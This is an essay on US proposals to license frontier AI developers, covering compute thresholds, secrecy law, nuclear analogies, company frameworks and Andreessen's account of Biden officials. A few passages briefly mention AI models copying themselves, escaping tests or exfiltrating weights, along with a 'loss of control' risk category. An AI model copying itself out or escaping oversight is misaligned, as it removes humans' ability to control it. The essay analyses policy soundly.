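Developers could almost immediately produce the ability with training runs below the 10^26-operation threshold, and after about 15 months they could do so below a threshold ten times lower. After three years, matching a training run that costs $100 million today would cost under $500,000, even if chips got no cheaper.

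The later rows probably exaggerate what a small developer could do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a sixfold gain at the frontier may be much smaller for a developer with a hundredth of the computing power. In an older forecast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) projected that the cost of a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. A slower rate would delay the erosion by months or a few years but wouldn't stop it.

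In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan had expected the most powerful models to pass any threshold drawn in 2025 within a few years, which would have limited the damage. That may still be true of the very strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's top models probably did use more than 10^26 FLOPs.

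Ordinary models keep crossing fixed compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute by the end of 2028. An agency that used such a threshold could have to review hundreds of ordinary models, while a small but dangerous model would need no licence.

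### Lower thresholds, tests and company rules

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that 10^25 is about 100 times less than the leading models use. He argues in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that it could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that an Anthropic-written bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

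Even if everyone agreed on a number, the government would have trouble changing it quickly. Mark and Scher write that a significant federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, up to 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a second review. These steps can total 240 days, not counting drafting. At the sixfold rate, a developer would then need about a third as much computation as when the process began. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from parts of this procedure.

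Most supporters of compute thresholds agree that computation should not be the only criterion. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends them as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely, and says that regulators should update them and add other measures. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if only models that showed dangerous abilities needed a licence, companies would have a reason not to look for those abilities. An agency could avoid most of that problem by requiring tests from every developer above a low threshold, but it would still have to choose that threshold and revise it.

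Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies rather than models. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to this year. Legislators can follow company budgets more easily than training methods, and the list of companies changes more slowly than the list of models. The rules would also cover lax security, internal use of unreleased models, and systems built from many small models, none of which depend on the size of one training run. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

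This is the best of the three replies for a proposal to license a few frontier developers, because it regulates those same companies. But it does not cover small companies that find cheap methods, and judging by the table, there could be more of them every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They fear that strict controls on who may own or use such models would threaten personal liberty, and they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

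A law can also combine the two kinds of trigger. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a California bill introduced in December 2026 would cover a developer only if it had both spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months and trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. These thresholds would exclude the start-ups Sacks is worried about.

### Secrecy and the First Amendment

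If better algorithms keep weakening control over chips, a government might try to keep the algorithms secret. The investor Marc Andreessen says Biden administration officials talked of doing this. Mark and Scher think such a policy could be sound but would be hard to defend in court.

Mark and Scher's argument starts with whether code counts as speech. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He said the rule kept him from publishing or teaching it. A federal district court held that software could be protected speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not weights, which only give instructions to a machine.

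If so, an order against publishing algorithms would have to meet the strict test for prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing a Defense Department study and lost, even though the study was classified. As Mark and Scher read that case, the test is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

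The government persuaded a judge to temporarily block *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, in the only case where a court has directly addressed information that is secret from its creation. The judge knew what hydrogen bombs do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI's dangers had not been demonstrated in the same way. They also wrote that there was no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. Since the Hugging Face attack, the government has had more evidence of AI's dangers, though none showing harm close to that of a hydrogen bomb.

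An agency that licensed AI models but left research papers alone would avoid the most serious constitutional problems. Courts can accept a licensing scheme that restrains speech if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify a refusal. They would apply an even more lenient standard if they decided that the safety tests were aimed at dangerous conduct rather than at particular topics or opinions.

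Mark and Scher find the Atomic Energy Act's administrative design useful. Congress itself gave one agency authority over restricted data, along with a way to declassify it. They think Congress would have to give an AI agency similarly explicit powers, because the Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation when an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. The Court has never ruled on whether the act's secrecy provisions are constitutional, so the act is a weak precedent on that point.

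AI developers might not be able to keep their methods secret in any case. The basic physics of the bomb was public before the war, but in 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong result, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. By contrast, someone who learns a better way to train an AI model needs only enough chips to use it, and can send the method to a colleague in seconds.

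### What could carry over from nuclear regulation

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can give up most of the bomb analogy and still make a good case based on reactors. In both industries, a few organisations run large, expensive sites where mistakes can hurt people outside, and safety depends on daily practice as much as on design. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point by contrasting drugs with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because people keep finding new ways to attack or misuse a model after its release. They place the nuclear system, with its site licences, continuous inspection, security clearances and formal operator training, at the strict end of what their rules for companies might require.

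Mark and Scher would borrow the requirement that reactors have built-in protection against accidents. For AI, this could mean keeping some systems off outside networks and preventing people or models from copying the weights out. These precautions apply directly to models that escape from a test, and their usefulness does not depend on whether chips resemble uranium.

Some inspection is starting without a licensing law. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development. But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily, whereas a federal inspector with powers like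 the NRC's could insist on access and act on evidence that METR saw but could not publish.

Companies also have a selfish reason to develop a safety culture, in which staff report problems early and managers listen. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls AI companies "hostages of one another", since one company's recklessness can push the others to follow and a serious accident could discredit them all. Bhardwaj thinks they could learn from the nuclear industry, which faced a similar problem and managed to regulate itself.

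This argument for inspection is strongest while the most dangerous models come from a few companies with enormous data centres. If the sixfold rate continues, such models may be developed at sites that inspectors are not watching. The argument also does not support a quota, since the NRC's resident inspectors work in an industry with no legal limit on the number of plants.

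## AI companies' calls for licensing, and the charge that they protect incumbents

The AI companies that proposed licences or compulsory testing did not ask for a limit on the number of developers, but critics accuse them of wanting rules that would keep competitors out. OpenAI asked for less government power in 2026 than in 2023, while Anthropic asked for more.

### OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023

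On May 16, 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Independent experts would audit the results.

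Altman was less definite about who would need a licence. He thought a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training would be the easiest to set, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred one based on what a model could do. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licence, since he had in mind the much more powerful ones he expected later. He said the regulatory pressure "should be on us", and on Google and the few other companies in the lead.

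Altman came closest to favouring a small industry when Senator Cory Booker asked him about corporate concentration. He expected only a few companies to be able to build the most advanced models. He saw some benefit in that, because the government would have fewer to watch, but he did not ask for a cap, and he thought there had to be enough companies to give consumers a choice.

The senators pressed the nuclear comparison. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Peter Welch said the same should be true of AI systems, and Altman called this "a great analogy". Altman also cited the UN's nuclear agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as a precedent for an international regulator, according to TribLive's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023). Later that month,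 in a post on governing superintelligence, OpenAI again proposed an international authority similar to the IAEA. It would inspect and restrict the most powerful projects, while those below a high threshold would be exempt from licences and audits. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons but does not license companies, so this comparison supports inspection better than licensing.

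Microsoft published a blueprint, *Governing AI*, the same month. It called for licensing developers of highly capable models and the data centres that run them, which would have included Microsoft's own. It proposed no limit on the number of either kind of licence.

The idea was popular at the hearing. The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a new federal agency. IBM's Christina Montgomery was the main dissenter. She wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI and thought existing agencies could enforce many of them.

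Anderljung and colleagues set out the academic version of the proposal in a paper later in 2023. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked for AI companies, two at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The group thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if milder methods, such as fining companies that broke safety rules, looked inadequate. Like Altman, they worried that licensing the models that existed then would burden developers too much. They cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, as a precedent for licensing a model's development as opposed to its release.

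They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that governments could abuse their control over models. To limit the concentration of power, they wanted the authorities to be able to act against abuses of market dominance and to support wide access to low-risk systems. The most detailed early argument for licensing therefore already included much of the criticism that opponents later made.

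### The two frameworks of June 2026

Three years later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law with compulsory testing but no licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would do the testing. Once CAISI had enough expertise, companies would have to let it evaluate their most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The company would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. In 2023 Altman had agreed with Graham that an agency should "clearly" be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence, a power the 2026 plan would not create.

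OpenAI still wanted stricter testing rules than the White House, which had made testing voluntary in an executive order that week. The administration also put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, whereas OpenAI preferred civilian scientists, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a stricter one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed regulating them in the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that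 failed. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, arguing that nobody yet knew what the dangers would look like or how to test for them, but he now thought there was enough evidence. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need harsher measures. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a separate framework, which would cover only developers that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and give an independent evaluator access to their best models. If a company broke the rules or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could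 seek fines or a ban on further releases. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

The framework offers several ways to restrain the agency. Congress could require it to sue for each of these remedies, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. Under such rules, a company would not need permission for each release, because the agency would have to find a violation and act on it, so the arrangement falls a little short of licensing in the strict sense. The framework discusses licences only for the evaluators.

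| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Who would decide on release | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Developers above a compute or capability line | A licensing agency | None |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Developers of highly capable models, and their data centres | A licensing agency | None |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Models that could threaten public safety | A licensing authority, if milder methods failed | None |
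| OpenAI, 2026 | The "most capable" models, not yet defined | The developer, after a government evaluation | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Developers above 10^25 operations and a revenue or spending test | The developer, unless an agency or court stopped it | None |

### How rules without a cap could still keep companies out

Critics who say these rules would entrench incumbents point first to fixed costs. A company needs roughly the same safety reports, outside evaluators and security staff whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a small company spends a much larger share of its income on them. Delay also hurts a small company more. An established developer can keep selling its current model while officials examine the next one, but a new company may have nothing else to sell.

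The leading companies may also find the rules easy to follow because they already do what the rules require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and foreign AI laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. There is an innocent explanation, since legislators copy existing practices and modest bills pass more easily. But a newcomer would still have to set up from scratch the practices its established rivals already follow.

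In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) finds the same problem in how CAISI would measure danger. CAISI would have to work with the companies, and partly from their own data, to develop measurements of the most serious dangers. Khan thinks whoever defines the measurements decides what counts as dangerous, and that this influence could outlast the statute. It would also be harder to see than lobbying over a bill.

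People with very different politics argue that licensing could entrench incumbents. At the 2023 hearing the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who supported an agency, warned that regulation could "keep out the little players" and otherwise achieve nothing. Tom Wheeler bases his argument on his experience running the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He writes for Brookings that broadcasting licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but that the industry got these expectations weakened or removed until the licences mainly protected their holders.

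Wheeler's experience is good evidence of how licence holders behave, but an AI permit may restrict entry less than a broadcasting licence does. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so licensing one necessarily excludes another, whereas one company's AI model doesn't stop another company's from working. Wheeler also supports regulation, and wants a new federal agency with standards for everyone who offers AI, not only the small group that Altman would have licensed.

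David Sacks opposes having an agency at all. In August 2026 he called Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that approvals would be slow and that China would gain an advantage because it would not impose the same constraints. The investor Joe Lonsdale and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also say that licensing would protect the leading developers. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Lonsdale backs start-ups and Cohere competes with much larger companies.

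Sacks was writing during a quarrel that began on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. Kahn (2026) describes the quarrel in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The investor Gavin Baker said several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this to mean that Anthropic imagined a future in which only it and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later noted that Amodei himself had not directly denied it.

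Amodei answered the wider charge by writing that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, and he pointed to the exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training costs. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, but said this was very different from a world with only one or a few companies. Baker's story is second-hand and relies on anonymous sources, so it is weak evidence. The exemptions are in a published document, so anyone can work out whom they would help.

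### What $20 million a year would do

If compliance cost each developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue on it, based on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion annualized. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent, which few could afford. The $20 million figure is hypothetical, but Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI and counts about five frontier developers, which would each pay $20 million if they split that cost equally.

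Anthropic's proposed exemption changes the result for small companies. The smaller companies in the table are assumed to spend less than $1 billion a year on research.

| Yearly AI revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with a $500 million exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 4% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

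A small company would pay nothing until it grew past the threshold, and then it would face the full cost at once. Khan calls a similar effect in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier group. Under Anthropic's version, the cost would be unwelcome but probably wouldn't put the company out of business. If the company's revenue doubled the following year, the cost would fall to 2 per cent of revenue, and Congress could also phase the duties in. The cost of OpenAI's version can't be estimated, because the plan does not say where the threshold would be or who would pay.

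A revenue exemption does not help every newcomer. A start-up with no sales but a research budget of more than $1 billion would have to comply if it trained a large enough model, and it is the kind of company most likely to challenge the leaders. But a $20 million compliance bill would be at most 2 per cent of its budget. The need for chips and researchers is a much higher barrier, and already keeps almost everybody out. If better algorithms continue to bring a sixfold gain each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years, and a $20 million compliance bill would then matter a great deal. Anthropic's exemption would still cover a company spending so little, at least until its revenue passed $500 million.

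Delay could cost much more than compliance. If an agency took three months to approve the start-up's first model, the start-up would spend $250 million while it waited, more than twelve times its yearly compliance bill. Some of that money would pay for useful work on its next model. Anthropic, if it were also waiting for approval of a new model, would still collect about $1.3 billion a week from the models it already sold.

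The agency's discretion to block models adds another cost. If investors see a one-in-ten chance that the agency will block a model that took $1 billion to build, they have to allow for an expected loss of $100 million. A company with a dozen models can survive a refusal that would bankrupt a company with one. To reduce this risk, Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and would give developers a fast route to court. A quota would be harsher than any fee or delay because it can shut out even a newcomer that meets every standard.

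Sacks's argument about queues is therefore stronger than his argument about costs. It also applies more to Anthropic's plan than to OpenAI's, in which a late evaluation can't hold up a release. But Khan points out that under OpenAI's deadline rule, a model goes on sale untested if CAISI is too busy to test it. A longer deadline or a power to refuse releases would make the tests count for more, but would also give officials more ways to shut out newcomers. More staff would ease this trade-off, though CAISI would have to compete for them with the companies it was testing.

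Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, thinks the fear of regulation is overdone. San Francisco's restaurants have to follow food safety and labour rules, which are probably easier for big chains than for family businesses, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that compliance costs need not destroy competition in a business that is cheap to enter. It is less reassuring about an industry with about five leading firms, where losing one or two possible entrants would make a large difference.

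### Open-weight models

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe as deployed, with its safeguards taken into account. A model with published weights would be less likely to pass than an equally capable closed one, however much money its developer had. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer who keeps making them.

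There is a sound safety reason to treat open models differently, because they are harder to control. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers be able to withdraw a model at short notice, which could mean not publishing the weights until doing so appears safe. But the different treatment also affects competition, because many small companies build their products on free models that are, in Wheeler's words, "good enough" for a wide range of uses. If Meta stopped publishing its best weights while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs, these companies would have to pay a closed developer, settle for an older model or use a Chinese one.

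OpenAI's plan would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that relied on such systems for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover the whole system, including its safeguards, so a small company that modified an open-weight model might need a new evaluation before it could sell to the government. But Khan notes that a developer can't report incidents it never sees, so developers of open-weight models would in practice escape the plan's duty to report them.

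Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Anthropic's framework has no separate provision for these models. Most would be exempt because their developers are too small, so the framework would cause difficulty only for large companies that publish very capable models. Few companies do so, but many smaller businesses depend on their models.

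### What the companies did when legislators acted

Some leading AI developers have opposed strict rules, which one would not expect if such rules were as good for them as their critics believe. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though it spared start-ups by applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic objected to the first version but wrote, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

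Amodei recalls having "mixed feelings" about the bill. He worried that a rigid list of requirements, written before anyone understood the risks, could make a company devote 95 per cent of its compliance work to things that hardly mattered. He says this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, though the company could change that policy. Anthropic later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and asked for more once its models had shown dangerous abilities, which fits his explanation.

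OpenAI's record is less consistent. It asked for licences in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and came to support California's milder law, SB 53, after the Hugging Face hack. In July 2026 its global affairs chief praised the state laws as a step towards a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The company's June framework would have Congress adopt the main requirements of these laws and then override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the states quickly but was slow to adopt the requirements, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones were working.

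The opposition to SB 1047 counts against the idea that big AI companies welcome any regulation because it hurts small rivals more. They may still support rules they can shape and resist rules they can't, and OpenAI's record fits that narrower charge fairly well. Anthropic's framework fits it less well, because it would leave state laws in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict, and because most of the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The framework might still help Anthropic against those competitors if Anthropic finds the tests easier to pass. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Sacks and Baker were making them by August.

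## Marc Andreessen's account of a plan for two or three AI companies

None of the licensing plans that AI companies published limited the number of developers, but the investor Marc Andreessen says Biden administration officials had a limit in mind. He and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, met officials in Washington in May 2024. By his account, the officials said that AI would be left to two or three large companies under government control. That would be a cartel in the looser sense. Nobody has published such a plan, and the administration never proposed a rule requiring a licence to develop AI.

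### What Andreessen and Horowitz said

Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan about the meetings in late November 2024, three weeks after Donald Trump won the election, and called them the most alarming he had ever been in. He described the plan as "full government control" of "a small number of large companies", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. He said the officials had told him not to bother with start-ups, because the government would not permit them to succeed. Andreessen answered "You endorse Donald Trump" when Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that.

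In December he gave a more detailed version to Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press, in which the small number of companies was now two or three. He said officials had told him flatly not to fund AI start-ups. By his account, the government would protect the chosen companies from competition and dictate what they did. Andreessen said "I'm paraphrasing" as he came to this part, so the image of the government wrapping the companies in a cocoon may be his rather than the officials'.

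He said his account of the next exchange was close to word for word. He had asked how the government could lock AI down when universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind it. The officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to this mathematics if it decided it had to.

Andreessen repeated this account to Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in January 2025. In the part that Mind Matters reprinted, he says he and Horowitz met "very senior people in the White House", and that the officials spoke of carrying out their AI agenda in a second Biden term.

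Horowitz's account of the classification remark is milder. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded in February 2026, he says he brought up math himself, arguing that AI is only math, so anyone who regulates models is outlawing math. An official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and pointed out that the government had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s.

The official was responding to Horowitz's suggestion that regulating mathematics was absurd, and gave an example of the government doing something like it. The example was fair, since the law on restricted data did make some physics secret. But saying that the government has a power is different from planning to use it, and even in Andreessen's version the officials said "if". Andreessen and Horowitz disagree about which of them prompted the remark, which is unsurprising after almost two years. They agree that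 someone in the White House compared AI to classified physics, and the remark probably was made in some form, though Horowitz is Andreessen's business partner and therefore not an independent witness.

Horowitz also argued that nuclear secrecy achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union got the design of the bomb anyway. Spies passed it the design during the war, before the AEC existed. The theft supports guarding a laboratory's secrets more than it supports leaving them unclassified.

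The two investors gave an earlier account of officials' views on start-ups in July 2024, when they explained on their podcast why they were backing Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes it at length. Horowitz complained that people in the White House thought they knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. He thought they had never heard of distillation, a cheap way to train a small model on the answers of a larger one.

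In this version the officials were making a common forecast. A year earlier, Sam Altman had told the Senate the same thing about the most advanced models. An official who believed it might well advise an investor not to fund start-ups that would compete with OpenAI. By November, Andreessen was describing a threat that the government would stop the start-ups itself. The officials may have said both things, but someone could easily leave a tense meeting having heard the forecast as a threat. Without notes from the meeting, nobody outside it can tell which happened.

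Neither man names the official in these passages. On the July podcast they listed people they had met in the administration, including the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They did not say that any of the three had described a plan for two or three companies. A writer at the conservative blog Power Line (2024) who liked Andreessen found this part of the Rogan interview "not at all clear" and wondered who was supposed to have laid out the plan.

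Andreessen had reasons to interpret what he heard in the worst light. His firm profits from start-ups, which a cap would have hurt. He had also given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump by the time he spoke to Rogan, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. But he sits on the board of Meta, which might have been one of the protected companies, so his financial interests were mixed.

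### Altman's denial

Weiss asked Altman about Andreessen's description later in December. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," Altman said, as quoted in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody had ever proposed letting only a few companies build AI and making them do as they were told. He doubted that the administration was competent enough to arrange such a plan.

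Altman praised Raimondo but called the administration as a whole "not that effective", so he was hardly defending it out of loyalty. But his company would probably have been one of the two or three companies, which gave him an obvious reason to deny the story whether or not it was true. He also wasn't at Andreessen's meetings.

Altman's denial is most useful as evidence that the companies didn't take part in any plan. If OpenAI and its rivals had agreed with officials to keep competitors out, that would have been close to a cartel in the legal sense, and Altman would have known. But Andreessen's account could be true without such an agreement, because officials could have planned to restrict the market without telling the companies that would benefit.

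### What the administration did in public

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the administration's main public measure on AI. It made some reporting compulsory, though Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) describes it as a push for voluntary testing. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to describe how they protected the model's weights and hand over the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report that too.

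The order required companies to file reports, but it gave officials no power to refuse permission for a training run or a release, and it set no limit on the number of developers. Few start-ups would have had to report. If an AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run at the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A start-up training a model for $10 million would have been far below the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

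Other evidence suggests that the government was not planning to protect a small group of companies. The order told agencies to promote competition in AI and to deal with concentrated control of its key inputs. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, which it suspected might harm competition. In July 2024, about two months after Andreessen's meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. A government that planned to restrict the mathematics of AI would not normally recommend letting companies publish the finished models.

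In August 2024 the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. The agreements gave the institute no veto. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden made the institute the industry's main point of contact for such tests and told it to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. He also told intelligence agencies to help protect American AI developers from foreign spies, and listed "competition in domestic AI development" among the things the government should promote.

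Some of this fits Andreessen's description. Officials were working closely with two leading companies, treating their models as a national security matter, and offering to protect their secrets. The memorandum also had a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check everything in it. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted models with published weights and did not restrict who could train a model in the United States. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

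In 2024, the Biden administration chose reports and voluntary tests over permits and did not restrict open models. Those public measures don't show what officials intended for a possible second term. The most likely explanation of Andreessen's account is that one or more officials expected a few companies to dominate AI, were comfortable with that, and said so bluntly to two investors who hated the idea. Someone in the White House may have wanted to go further, and the account is some evidence of that, but it is poor evidence that the administration had adopted a plan.

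### How the story changed the debate

Before Andreessen's account, the argument over licensing had been fairly technical. People disagreed about where to put a compute threshold and whether a small company could afford the paperwork. Critics who suspected the big companies of wanting protection had to argue from the rules' likely effects, but Andreessen gave them a claim about what officials intended. If officials had already picked the winners, the details of a licensing proposal would hardly matter, because the safety tests would be only an excuse.

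The story also spread much more easily than an argument about thresholds. One widely shared post presented the Rogan clip as proof that Biden had wanted regulatory capture in the style of the Chinese Communist Party. Regulatory capture usually means that companies control their regulator, so it is a strange term for Andreessen's account, in which the regulator would control the companies. His word "protect" linked the two ideas.

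Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office. His advisers kept criticising what Fortune (2026) calls the Biden era's "licensing regimes", although the order had not created a licensing regime for AI developers.

The clip circulated again around March 1, 2026, while the Trump administration was fighting Anthropic over how the military could use its models. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, shared it with the comment "True" and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as Biden's term ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that shares Sacks's view, reported that his post had nearly 60 million views.

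In 2024 Andreessen accused the government of planning to control a few unnamed companies. Sacks's version made one particular company appear to be behind the plan. But a job that an official took in 2025 is weak evidence of what anyone said to Andreessen in May 2024. Few people understand AI policy, and governments and AI companies both want to hire them, so some will move from one to the other. Such moves are a fair reason to want the waiting period for former regulators that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, whatever happened at the meetings.

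### When the Trump administration restricted models

Three months later, the government that Andreessen had backed restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, something the Biden administration had never done. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that executives at frontier companies had told *Politico* this improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

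Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, accused Andreessen and Horowitz of hypocrisy. He wrote that they had justified supporting Trump by saying Biden would shut down powerful models and pick winners, but that there were only "crickets" from them now that Trump was doing so. He found no public sign that either man regretted supporting Trump. Masnick thinks they cared about access all along. He quotes another investor, Jason Calacanis, who said Silicon Valley turned against Biden because he "didn't return their calls", while Trump would at least make a deal.

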